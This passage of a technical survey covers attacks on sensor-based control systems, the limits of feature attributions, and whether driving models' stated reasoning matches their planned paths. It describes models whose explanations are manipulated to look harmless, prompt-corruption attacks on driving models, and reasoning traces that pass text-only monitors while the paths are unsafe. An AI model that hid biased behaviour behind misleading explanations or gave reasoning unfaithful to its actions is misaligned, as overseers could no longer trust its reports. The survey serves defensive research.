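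The most doubtful assumption is the limit on the number of false sensors. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019), for instance, assumes that the designer knows how many sensors the attacker may control but not which ones. In a car whose sensors all report over one network, a single intrusion may give access to all of them, and the mathematics then offers no protection. Ordinary faults also count towards the limit. If the design tolerates one false sensor and snow has blinded a camera, the attacker needs only one more sensor to exceed the limit. Tests should therefore go one sensor beyond the limit to show whether the estimate becomes slightly worse or comes completely under the attacker's control.

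### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

All four defences can do well against one attack and fail against a slightly different one, so tests need adaptive attacks. A weak adaptive attack can also be misleading. Tramèr describes a detector of altered handwritten digits whose developers reported that, under adaptive attack, it missed at most 5% of altered images while rejecting up to 20% of normal ones. But their test allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. The low miss rate therefore showed that their attack was weak, because an attacker allowed such large changes can turn one digit into a normal image of another, which no detector could distinguish from an unaltered image.

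Developers can routinely check their test attacks by increasing the attacker's powers until the defence has to fail. A covert attacker, who controls all sensors and actuators, should be able to avoid every alarm. If a test attack with that much control still sets one off, the testers haven't found the best attack, and their results for attackers with less control aren't reliable.

No single test setting is enough. According to Urbina and colleagues, recordings from a working plant are best for counting false alarms, but researchers can't try out attacks on them. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are less realistic. A physical testbed lies in between. The team couldn't test stealthy attacks on the pumps in its own testbed because the pumps would have been damaged by the rapid switching. A developer may therefore need recordings for the false-alarm axis of the curve and a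 simulator for the other.

### What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm protects the controlled system only if a person or machine acts on it in time. A waterworks operator may have minutes to check a tank, but a car can leave its lane before the driver has understood the warning. The car therefore has to respond automatically, which makes false alarms more harmful. If it braked hard at every alarm from the detector described at the start of this section, it would do so every ten seconds.

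Urbina and colleagues call how to respond to alarms one of the biggest open problems. They suggest measuring the effect of a false response instead of the false-alarm rate. In earlier work, some of them switched a plant to open-loop control whenever they detected a sensor attack. The controller then ignored the sensors and calculated the plant's state from its own commands. They focused on ensuring that a switch triggered by a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe.

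Some systems can run without their sensors for much longer than others. A large tank with known inflow and outflow may be safe for a long time. A car travelling at 25 m/s with a heading error of one degree moves sideways at 0.44 m/s and uses up a 0.9 m margin in about two seconds, so it needs another source of position data. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) studies this option and compares simulated lane keeping under attack with and without a rule for switching sensors.

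After an alarm, the system has to correct its estimate as well as disconnect the false sensor, because the estimate already contains the error that the attacker built up. In the drift example, the estimated position could be 0.9 m off by the time of the alarm. The system can correct the estimate with a trusted sensor or go back to a state it recorded before the attack began, but the time of an alarm doesn't show when a slow attack began.

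An attacker can also exploit the response to an alarm, triggering false alarms to make a car brake or a plant shut down without having to falsify anything convincingly. The safest reactions to a first alarm are therefore reversible steps that cause little disruption, such as slowing down, keeping a larger distance or consulting another sensor. The cautious mode of Jiao and colleagues' lane-centring defence works this way. A full stop can wait for stronger evidence, provided the system stays safe in the meantime. Some systems can't stop safely. A patient who depends on an insulin pump still needs insulin after an alarm, so the designer has to decide in advance which dose the pump should give when the glucose reading can no longer be trusted.

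## Can a feature attribution reveal the attack?

After an alarm, an operator has to find the false sensor before disconnecting it. A feature attribution scores how much each reading contributed to one output, so a high score could point to the manipulated reading. However, the attribution describes only that output, whereas a guarantee covers every input in a region, and an attacker can choose any of them.

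A made-up function of two inputs shows the difference:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 0.1*x* + 10 · max(0, *y* − 0.9), with the limit *f* ≤ 2.

At (10, 0.5) the output is 1. The second term is zero there and stays zero if *y* changes slightly, so the gradient is 0.1 for *x* and 0 for *y*. An explanation based on this gradient correctly gives *y* no weight. If an attacker then raises *y* to 1.05, the output rises to 2.5 and exceeds the limit. The explanation is still correct for (10, 0.5), but the gradient it uses describes only small changes from that point.

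A guarantee for the same function could be that *f* ≤ 2 for every *x* from 0 to 10 and every *y* from 0 to 1. This is true because the largest value in that region is 0.1 · 10 + 10 · 0.1 = 2. The guarantee covers only that region, so a defender knows that some other safeguard has to rule out values of *y* outside 0 to 1. But it doesn't explain why the output was 1 at (10, 0.5).

### How gradient maps, LIME and SHAP compute their scores

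A gradient map scores each input by how fast the output changes when only that input changes slightly. For an image, this gives one score per pixel, which software can display as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced such maps for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2014). These maps are quick to compute but require access to the network's internals.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), needs only the model's outputs. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

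These scores depend on how widely LIME samples. In the example, copies with *y* between 0.4 and 0.6 never reach the bend at 0.9, so *y* gets a score of 0. If the copies are spread evenly over *y* from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, the fitted coefficient is 0.28. Both numbers are far below the true slope beyond the bend, which is 10.

SHAP divides the output among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Lundberg and Lee presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It compares the actual input with reference data, such as recordings of normal operation. With two inputs and a single reference point (*x*₀, *y*₀), the score for *y* is

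½ [*f*(*x*, *y*) − *f*(*x*, *y*₀)] + ½ [*f*(*x*₀, *y*) − *f*(*x*₀, *y*₀)].

SHAP scores *y* by the effect of switching it from its reference value to its actual one, averaged over whether *x* has already switched. With (0, 0) as the reference, *x* scores 1 and *y* scores 0 at (10, 0.5). At (10, 1.05), *x* still scores 1 and *y* scores 1.5. So once the limit is broken, SHAP correctly identifies *y* as the main cause.

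With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could switch. The 53 channels of the Tennessee Eastman process give about 9 quadrillion combinations of switched and unswitched inputs, so for most models SHAP has to rely on samples or shortcuts. Many of these combinations describe states that a plant could never be in, such as a closed valve with full flow through it, so the scores depend partly on how the model behaves in impossible situations.

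Feature attribution methods often disagree. On the network-traffic classifier described earlier, Jemaa and colleagues ran each method twice on the same records. SHAP gave identical results, but LIME's scores and rankings changed every time. They then compared both with a formal method that finds a minimal set of inputs sufficient for the decision. The average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 0 means no relation.

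Jemaa and colleagues conclude that the formal explanations are more correct. The low correlations support this less than they seem to, because the formal method only sorts inputs into relevant and irrelevant. Even a full ranking that agreed with it perfectly would have a correlation of no more than about 0.87. A decision can also have several minimal sets, and SHAP may reasonably rank inputs from a different set higher.

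### An attribution sees only what the model sees

In an observation attack, the attribution method uses the same false readings as the model. In the made-up example of the speeding car, the controller receives a reading of 1.48 m/s whether the true speed is 1.48 m/s or, under attack, 1.53 m/s, so its action and the attribution scores are the same in both cases.

This limit also applies to noisy readings and long recordings. Let *P* and *Q* again be the distributions of the readings in normal operation and under attack, and let *P*′ and *Q*′ be the distributions of the attribution scores computed from them. Then

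*D*(*Q*′‖*P*′) ≤ *D*(*Q*‖*P*).

By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on the readings can make the two cases easier to tell apart than they already were. In the slowest version of the drift example, with a shift of 0.001 m, the best possible detector has a detection rate only about 19 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, and a test that uses attribution scores can't do better.

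Attributions can still reveal evidence that a particular detector misses. Jemaa and colleagues' detector uses them to check whether the inputs behind a decision are the usual ones for that class. But when an attacker supplies readings that match a plausible false state, the attributions match that state too.

### Changing the explanation but not the output

An attacker may also target the explanation. In the example function, the output is 1 at (10, 0.899) and 1.01 at (10, 0.901). The function bends between these points, and the gradient for *y* jumps from 0 to 10, so *y* goes from no weight to a hundred times the weight of *x*. Many neural networks compute functions with a large number of such bends, so their gradients can change abruptly while their outputs barely move.

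Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that barely visible changes to an image can alter the explanation of a classifier's output almost arbitrarily while the output stays nearly the same. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can make biased decisions on real data while LIME and SHAP produce explanations that make it look harmless.

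The two results require different access: altering an image takes access to the input, as in an observation attack, while only someone who built or tampered with a model can make it produce misleading explanations. An operator who buys a controller and checks it with SHAP alone is therefore trusting the supplier. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) describes further work in which changes to a model's weights corrupted its explanations for many inputs at once while the model stayed accurate.

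Explanations can also fail without an attacker. Anchors selects parts of an image that are supposed to be almost sufficient for the classifier's decision. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested this in *VERIX* by keeping the selected parts and overlaying the rest with other images. They made 1,000 such changes to each image, and the classifier kept its decision every time for only 37 of 100 handwritten digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. It labeled one "keep right" sign with a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

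### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some attributions can be useless for predicting how a model behaves. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the reference data.
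- They are linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate parts, the scores follow from the scores of the parts.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, and neural networks easily meet this requirement.

Suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide whether a small increase in *y* would change the output. Under these conditions, no rule based on the scores alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For any such rule, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

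An attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity can give an input the same score whether the input has no effect on the output or a very strong one. Suppose *y* averages 0.5 in the reference data and its present value is also 0.5. One model's output does not depend on *y*. In a second model, *y* contributes 10(*y* − 0.5) to the output, so raising *y* by 0.1 raises the output by 1. If a term depends only on *y*, completeness and linearity require its score to equal the term's present value minus its average over the reference data, which is 0 for both models.

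This example works because *y* is exactly at its average. That coincidence isn't necessary in richer models, which can behave in any way near the present input and offset this elsewhere, leaving the average and the score unchanged.

The theorem shows only that a SHAP score by itself can't rule out the bad cases, not that SHAP fails on a typical model. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. A gradient gives the right answer for a tiny change in *y*, but in the example at the start of this section, the danger came from a larger change.

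Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, then testing the model directly. To find out whether *y* can push *f* past its limit, an engineer can keep *x* at 10 and try *y* = 0.5, 0.6 and so on. At 1.1 the output is 3. This is easy for one input, but trying ten values for each of 53 channels would mean 10⁵³ combinations. Direct testing therefore suits specific questions about a few inputs, but a claim about all combinations needs a proof.

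### Which sensor caused the alarm?

Plant operators want to know which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated. Many learned detectors reconstruct each reading from the others, so the simplest attribution method ranks sensors by how much each reading differs from its reconstructed value.

The flow-meter example shows when this ranking fails. The detector reconstructs every reading as the average of all four meters. If an attacker shifts one meter by *d*, the average moves by 0.25*d*. The shifted meter then differs from the average by 0.75*d* and the others by 0.25*d*, so the ranking correctly puts the shifted meter first. If the attacker shifts three meters by *d*, those three differ from the average by 0.25*d* and the unaltered meter by 0.75*d*, so the ranking would lead the operator to repair the only meter that is still accurate.

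Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested attribution methods on attacks from several industrial datasets in which the manipulated component was known. The methods performed worse than earlier work had suggested, partly because detectors often caught an attack either immediately or long after it began, and attributions computed at those times were inaccurate. A likely reason is that the first readings contain little evidence of the attack, while later the disturbance has spread through the plant and other sensors deviate more than the manipulated one.

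Accuracy also varied greatly with the kind of attack. The methods had particular trouble with actuators that have only a few settings, such as a valve that is either open or closed. Each setting is normal on its own, so an attack is visible only when the setting doesn't fit the other readings. Combining several attribution methods made up for some of their weaknesses. Fung and colleagues think attributions have more potential in work that doesn't have to happen in real time, such as investigating an incident afterward.

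An attribution also depends on how well the detector has learned the process. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) used SHAP to explain two detectors' responses to a simulated attack on the Tennessee Eastman process. The SHAP scores for the standard detector, which often missed attacks of this kind, were small and contradictory. For a detector trained on such attacks, the scores were high for the coolant flow and the valve settings, which the attacker had manipulated. This is one example of an attack the second detector was trained to recognise, so it doesn't show how well SHAP would identify the cause of a new one.

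Operators who rely on explanations could become targets themselves. Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that people under stress focus on what stands out, so an obvious but minor disturbance can draw attention away from a more dangerous one. They also expect attackers to exploit operators' trust in automated explanations. Together, these ideas suggest a decoy attack, in which the explanation points to a harmless sensor while the real manipulation continues elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, since the paper treats attacks on explanations as a future challenge and its detection results don't measure how operators would react.

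Evidence about whether explanations help operators is scarce. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the use of explanations in computer security and found user studies in only 14% of cases. Most of the work was meant to help people make decisions, but few researchers had checked whether it did. A reasonable precaution is to inspect the top-ranked sensor first and compare it with an independent measurement before disconnecting anything.

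### Training for stable explanations

Training a model so that its gradients change little can make its explanations harder to manipulate. Some methods penalise curvature, and others train on inputs altered to distort the explanation. Wicker and colleagues note that such methods can't rule out a better attack, so they instead calculate a limit on how much any attack within a given budget can change the explanation.

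One method starts with a range for every input, such as its present value plus or minus *ε*. It calculates the range of possible values at each layer of the network, then works backwards to get a range for each entry of the gradient. The gradient map for any input within the starting ranges must lie inside these gradient ranges. The calculation takes about as long as running the network four times, and it can also cover changes to the network's weights.

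The ranges may be wider than necessary, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. The basic method assumes that the network uses fully connected or convolutional layers, and activation functions that never switch between rising and falling. Because the limits are differentiable, developers can reduce them during training. Wicker and colleagues tested this training on six datasets, ranging from financial tables to colour medical images, and report that only their method produced networks with certified explanations on all six.

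The certificate covers the stability of the explanation and doesn't guarantee that the output is safe. Near (10, 0.5), with *y* allowed to vary by 0.1, the gradient for *y* is 0 throughout, so the explanation is stable but doesn't reveal what happens at *y* = 1.05. With *y* near 0.85 and the same allowed variation, the gradient ranges from 0 to 10, and the certificate would fail.

Making explanations more stable can also make a model less accurate. Wicker and colleagues show on a simple two-dimensional problem that stronger stability settings make the network increasingly linear, until it can only separate the classes with a straight line. Some processes behave nonlinearly, for example when a relief valve opens at a certain pressure. A linear model of such a process would have a stable explanation but describe the plant incorrectly.

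### Explanations that carry a proof

VeriX, the method of Wu and colleagues, divides the inputs into an explanation and a remainder. It proves that the classifier's label stays the same if the inputs in the explanation keep their values and the rest change by up to *ε*. For a network that estimates a number, it proves that the estimate changes by no more than a chosen tolerance *δ*.

VeriX goes through the inputs one at a time. A solver checks whether the output could change too much if this input and all those already set aside vary by up to *ε*. If the solver proves that it can't, VeriX sets the input aside as irrelevant; otherwise, the input becomes part of the explanation. When the check fails because a harmful change exists, the solver also returns an example of that change. If the solver always reaches an answer, removing even one input from the final explanation would invalidate the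 proof, although checking the inputs in a different order might have led to a shorter explanation.

In the example at (10, 0.5), the output can rise by 1 before it reaches the limit, so *δ* = 1 is a sensible tolerance. With *ε* = 0.6, *y* can reach 1.1 and raise the output by 2, so *y* belongs in the explanation. The input *x* can change the output by only 0.06, so it is irrelevant. VeriX therefore identifies *y*, which the gradient gave no weight. But with *ε* = 0.1, neither input can change the output by more than 1, so the explanation is empty.

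The proof assumes that nobody changes the readings in the explanation, but an attacker has good reason to change them. A defender can therefore use the explanation as a list of readings to protect, though the list applies only to one input and one value of *ε*. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues used an *ε* of 0.5%, little more than one of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness, and a sticker on a sign changes pixels far more than that.

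They also tested a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using an *ε* of 5%. The explanations included the centreline and a more distant line, as one would hope, but also an area in the foreground that often contains no line. The proof shows that changes elsewhere in the image keep the estimate close to its original value. It doesn't show that the original estimate was right, and on average this network was wrong by 0.82 m.

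*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proves nearly the opposite claim with a method called ViTaX. The user first chooses a particularly dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the image's features by how strongly they affect the score for the wrong sign. It then looks for the longest list from the top of this ranking for which it can prove that the right sign scores higher than the wrong one, however the listed features change within *ε*, with all other features fixed.

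This guarantee is narrower than the paper's phrase "classification y persists" suggests. The condition used in the tests compares only two classes, so a third sign could still get the highest score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to the other classes.

A short list means that ViTaX could prove safety only against changes to a few features, because the list ends where the proof fails. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count short lists as better explanations because they are more focused. The lists for traffic signs averaged about 31 features. In a separate test, the team kept these features fixed and replaced the rest with parts of images of the wrong sign. The network then avoided the wrong sign in only 70% of trials.

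Both methods have been slow even on small networks. The table gives the average time for one image.

| Task | VeriX, main tests | VeriX, convolutional network, *ε* = 3% | VeriX, run by Wang and colleagues | ViTaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 175 s | 4,957 s | 700 s | 12 s |
| Traffic signs | 854 s | 12,935 s | 1,536 s | 47 s |

In VeriX's main tests, the digit network had two hidden layers of ten units each, and the traffic-sign network recognised only the ten most common of 43 sign types. The last two columns are the fairest comparison of the methods. ViTaX is faster mainly because it repeatedly halves the range of possible list lengths, which takes about ten checks for a 784-pixel digit, while VeriX checks every pixel. Its task is also easier because it involves one wrong class instead of all of them.

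Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on larger digit networks, with up to about 694,000 parameters, in less than 70 seconds per image. They used a different solver for these networks, and the source they cite for it is a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. The results may therefore hold only with a certain probability and shouldn't count as full proofs without further checking.

Wang and colleagues consider ViTaX most suitable for offline analysis. A developer could use it before release to examine dangerous confusions between signs, but it is too slow to use in a moving car. ViTaX takes about 47 seconds to analyse one traffic sign. In that time, a camera recording ten images a second would capture about 470 more, and each would need its own proof.

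## Does a driving model's stated reasoning describe what it does?

Feature scores are hard to read in a moving car, and some driving models produce explanations in words instead. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs a movement. Several recent ones for driving also output a reasoning trace, a short text that states a reason for the manoeuvre. A supervisor could read that the car is slowing for a red light and check this against the road. Like a feature attribution, a trace applies to one output and guarantees nothing about other inputs. Even for that output, it is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the path.

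### From camera images to a reason and a path

Much of the research uses Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, because anyone can download them and run them in a matching simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters and takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a short text prompt. A vision-language model turns these into one sentence that names a manoeuvre and its cause. A second network then refines random numbers in steps into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It uses the vision-language model's internal representation, which covers the images and the motion as well as the sentence.

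With *o* for the inputs, *z* for the trace and *p* for the path, the model

draws *z* from *P*(*z* | *o*), then draws *p* from *P*(*p* | *o*, *z*).

Both this order and the training suggest that the reason governs the path. According to *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's reinforcement learning for Alpamayo included a reward for paths that match the trace. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained this way, but the released version of Alpamayo 1, also called Alpamayo-R1, learned only from examples.

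But the second step also takes in the images and motion, *o*, so the path can depend on them directly, and nothing in the design forces it to depend on the trace, *z*. A trace may fit the path only because both come from the same inputs. To find out whether the trace influences the path, researchers have to change the trace while keeping everything else the same.

### What happens when someone changes the reason

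Chembu and colleagues tested one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace with five others, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five planned paths were practically the same. The replacements also made little difference to the paths planned by OpenREAD, another driving model, as long as it had the camera images, but its paths spread out when the team hid the images.

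One scene can show only that such a failure is possible, and the team claims no more than that. The result for Alpamayo may also reflect a flaw in the test. Replacing the trace didn't change the path, even when the team hid both the images and the motion history, which left the model little other input. Either the second network never uses the trace, or the replacement text didn't reach it.

A larger test suggests that the trace does have some influence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four models. Any edit can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

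effect = shift caused by the edit − shift caused by a paraphrase.

The shift is the average distance between the path planned from the changed trace and the path planned from the original. The table gives each effect as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The team tested ORION on a different set of scenes from the other three.

| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
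|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Alpamayo 1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION | 7.4% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the content of its reasoning trace. Changing the decision stated in the trace moved the end of the planned path by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, enough to matter on a road. Deleting the trace had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model plans much the same path without a stated reason, though a wrong reason can still push the path off course. Deleting the trace affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did.

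*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites two other studies that suggest a model's reasoning has some influence on its driving. VLADriveBench found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions and ORION's does not, which fits the table. The other study disturbed Alpamayo 1's sensor inputs and found that its paths deviated 5.3 times as much when the reasoning trace also changed. This could happen even if the reasoning had no influence on the path, since a stronger disturbance would tend to change both.

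### Stated and driven direction

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the accompanying paths. For every scene in which the trace included a plan to move left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

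The figures for Alpamayo probably exaggerate the problem, because the side on which a path ends also depends on the bends in the road. For example, a car following a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m at 10 m/s would travel 64 m during its 6.4-second path and end about 4 m to the right of its original line. If the car also moved half a metre to the left within its lane, as its trace announced, the comparison would still count this as a move to the right. Alpamayo often announces such small moves, for example to pass a stopped truck. Yu and colleagues judged paths with the lane in view and found that Alpamayo 1.5 carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of 100 cases. Their sample included easier manoeuvres, such as staying in the lane, and was limited to traces that they had judged sound.

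Agreement between a driving model's stated reasoning and its path is weak evidence that the reasoning influences the path. AutoVLA's paths, for example, matched the direction stated in its reasoning traces about nine times in ten, yet changing the meaning of the traces had little effect on the path. A likely explanation is that the model also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left can produce both a trace about turning left and a path to the left, without either affecting the other.

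### Hazards that the model detects but does not avoid

A mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its driving matters most when the reasoning correctly calls for braking. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed stationary obstacles in the lane ahead of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo 1.5. In 58.1% of the sampled plans, the car would have driven into the obstacle. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because the obstacle was only 8 m away, but most were avoidable.

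The failure could occur because the network doesn't register the obstacle, can't plan a stop, or registers the obstacle but doesn't use the information. The team ruled out the first cause with a simple linear classifier, which detected obstacles almost perfectly from the network's internal representation of the images. The second is unlikely because the same network planned safe stops when the team steered its planning from outside.

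The problem persisted in closed-loop simulation. In 24 scenes, a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the other vehicle drove on, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes. It never hit the other vehicle when that vehicle drove on.

In another test, the team turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance barely changed, growing by 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the words. Still, a supervisor reading the traces would have expected a very different plan.

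The car's own recent motion mainly determined the planned distance. Removing the motion history changed that distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping the trace had an even smaller effect than blanking the cameras. In real recordings, the planned distance followed the car's speed and was almost unrelated to the distance to the nearest object ahead. A defender should therefore protect the speed and motion readings at least as carefully as the cameras, although Cercola and colleagues did not test an attack on those readings.

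All the hazards were synthetic, because recorded traffic rarely includes a moving car approaching a stationary obstacle in its lane. For the same reason, a model can do well on ordinary driving data and still have this fault. The 58.1% figure applies to plans in deliberately dangerous scenes and does not measure how often such a car would crash on the road.

### ReasonBreak: two models under attack

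*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can alter the text prompt but not the images. The attacker corrupts the text but keeps its meaning, as a poor speech recogniser might. The models often changed their reasoning when the text was garbled, but cleanly written malicious instructions had little effect. In the earlier study of printed signs, by contrast, the meaning of the words misled models.

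The study tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in two settings. In the open-loop test, the models planned for 195 recorded samples, and their plans did not affect their next input. The attacker could try up to 100 corruptions per sample and needed only one to succeed. In the closed-loop test, the models drove through 50 simulated clips. Each planning step received one random corruption, so the attacker could not search for one that worked. The ranges in the table cover changes to different parts of the reasoning, such as the named object or the planned action.

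| Setting | Model | Meaning of the trace changed | Path changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Alpamayo 1 | 77–89% | 34% |
| Open loop | Alpamayo 1.5 | 42–63% | 12% |
| Closed loop | Alpamayo 1 | 48–62% | 72% |
| Closed loop | Alpamayo 1.5 | 40–44% | 48% |

The 89% for reasoning in the abstract is the open-loop rate for one part of the reasoning in Alpamayo 1, although the abstract gives it, along with 72% for the path, in a sentence that mentions closed-loop simulation. The highest closed-loop rate for reasoning is 62%.

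The path rates are higher in the closed loop even though that attacker could not choose the corruptions. Small errors can add up as the car moves, and the two tests also defined success differently. An open-loop attack succeeded if the planned path had at least 1 m more error than the undisturbed one, while a closed-loop attack succeeded if the extra error, averaged over some stretch of the drive, exceeded a threshold. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the error of an undisturbed run, but two simulated runs can also drift apart by chance, and 50 clips is a small sample.

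Changes in the reasoning trace and changes in the path were only weakly correlated. Some corruptions changed the reasoning and left the path nearly intact, while others did the opposite. In the open-loop test, Alpamayo 1's collision rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points when an attack changed the meaning of the trace, but rose by 5.8 points to 15.6% when an attack changed the model's path. Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate rose by at most 1.4 points after a change in meaning and by 10.7 points after a change in the path.

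In the open-loop test, the attacker's corruptions at least doubled the length of the reasoning trace in 25% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5. Planning time grows in proportion to trace length, so the car would receive its new path later.

A simple filter cut the attack's success rate against Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8% and added almost no delay. It converts the prompt to lower case, strips unusual characters and replaces misspelled words with the closest entries in a small vocabulary. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say it doesn't address attackers who adapt to it, change the meaning of the text or alter the images. A carmaker that needs only a few commands could let passengers choose from a fixed list, so that no free text reaches the planner.

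### What a supervisor learns from the trace

A supervisor who reads only the trace can approve an unsafe path because the stated reason is sound. Of the 100 sound traces in Yu and colleagues' study, nine came with an unsafe path, and all nine plans would have passed a check of the text. The scenes were chosen for variety, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary driving.

The second mistake is to reject a safe path because the model's stated reason for it is strange. Yu and colleagues judged 50 of 150 traces unreliable, 43 of them because they described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. One trace included an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Leaving extra room for a vehicle that isn't there usually does no harm.

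An attack can shift a driving model's path while barely changing its stated reasoning, or do the reverse. In the closed-loop runs of *ReasonBreak*, Alpamayo 1 drove into the wrong lane once, just after its path had shifted with little change in its reasoning. It left the road six times, and just before these departures its reasoning had changed considerably but its path hardly at all. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues warn against interpreting them causally. Still, they give a supervisor little reason to rely on a change in the wording as a warning.

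A model's reasoning trace contains some information about what the model has registered. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object that a trace had named, the new trace no longer mentioned it. A trace can therefore help an engineer investigate what the model took into account, even when it gives little information about where the car will go.

### Training for faithfulness

One approach is to train the model to make its stated reasoning match its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links, such as whether the description fits the images and whether the path carries out the decision. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded a driving model when Pinocchio rated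 the links consistent.

On about 20,000 new driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of cases with the new training, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. The new training increased the average path error by about 4% compared with the model rewarded only for accuracy. Google's Gemini model labelled the examples from which Pinocchio learned and also graded the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases, although its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of humans in a separate test.

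The test more relevant to safety used 66 scenes into which the team had edited hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The trained model's reasoning and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. Its path alone was appropriate in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo. All these tests were open-loop.

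Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model can still compute its path without using the trace. Training can also produce consistency by teaching the model to write reasons that suit the path it would have planned anyway. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for consistency had a related side effect in Alpamayo, tying its reasoning to familiar paths. On their questions about causes in traffic scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, while the general model they treat as its base scored 70.6%. Their hypothesis is based on comparing three models with different rewards, and they didn't retrain any of them to test it.

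### Checking the path against the trace

A monitor can instead treat each trace as a specification while the car is driving, and raise an alarm when the path doesn't match the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues built such monitors with a language model as the judge. Given only the path's raw coordinates, the judge could misclassify an ordinary bend as a lane change. Adding a description of the path relative to the lanes on the map raised the F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the judge.

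Inconsistency between a path and its reasoning trace was a useful warning sign. According to the human labels, 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. A monitor that flagged every inconsistent path and no others would therefore have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but about three quarters of its alarms would have been for safe paths. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, 5 of the 15 unsafe paths were consistent with their traces, so such a monitor would have missed a third of them.

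These figures also depend on people having first compared the traces with the scene and removed the 50 unreliable ones, which a car can't yet do. Without that step, the monitor would approve a path that faithfully carries out a bad decision. One of the rejected traces proposed moving left to overtake although a car was coming the other way, and the monitor would have reported no problem with a path that followed it.

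### Making the decision binding

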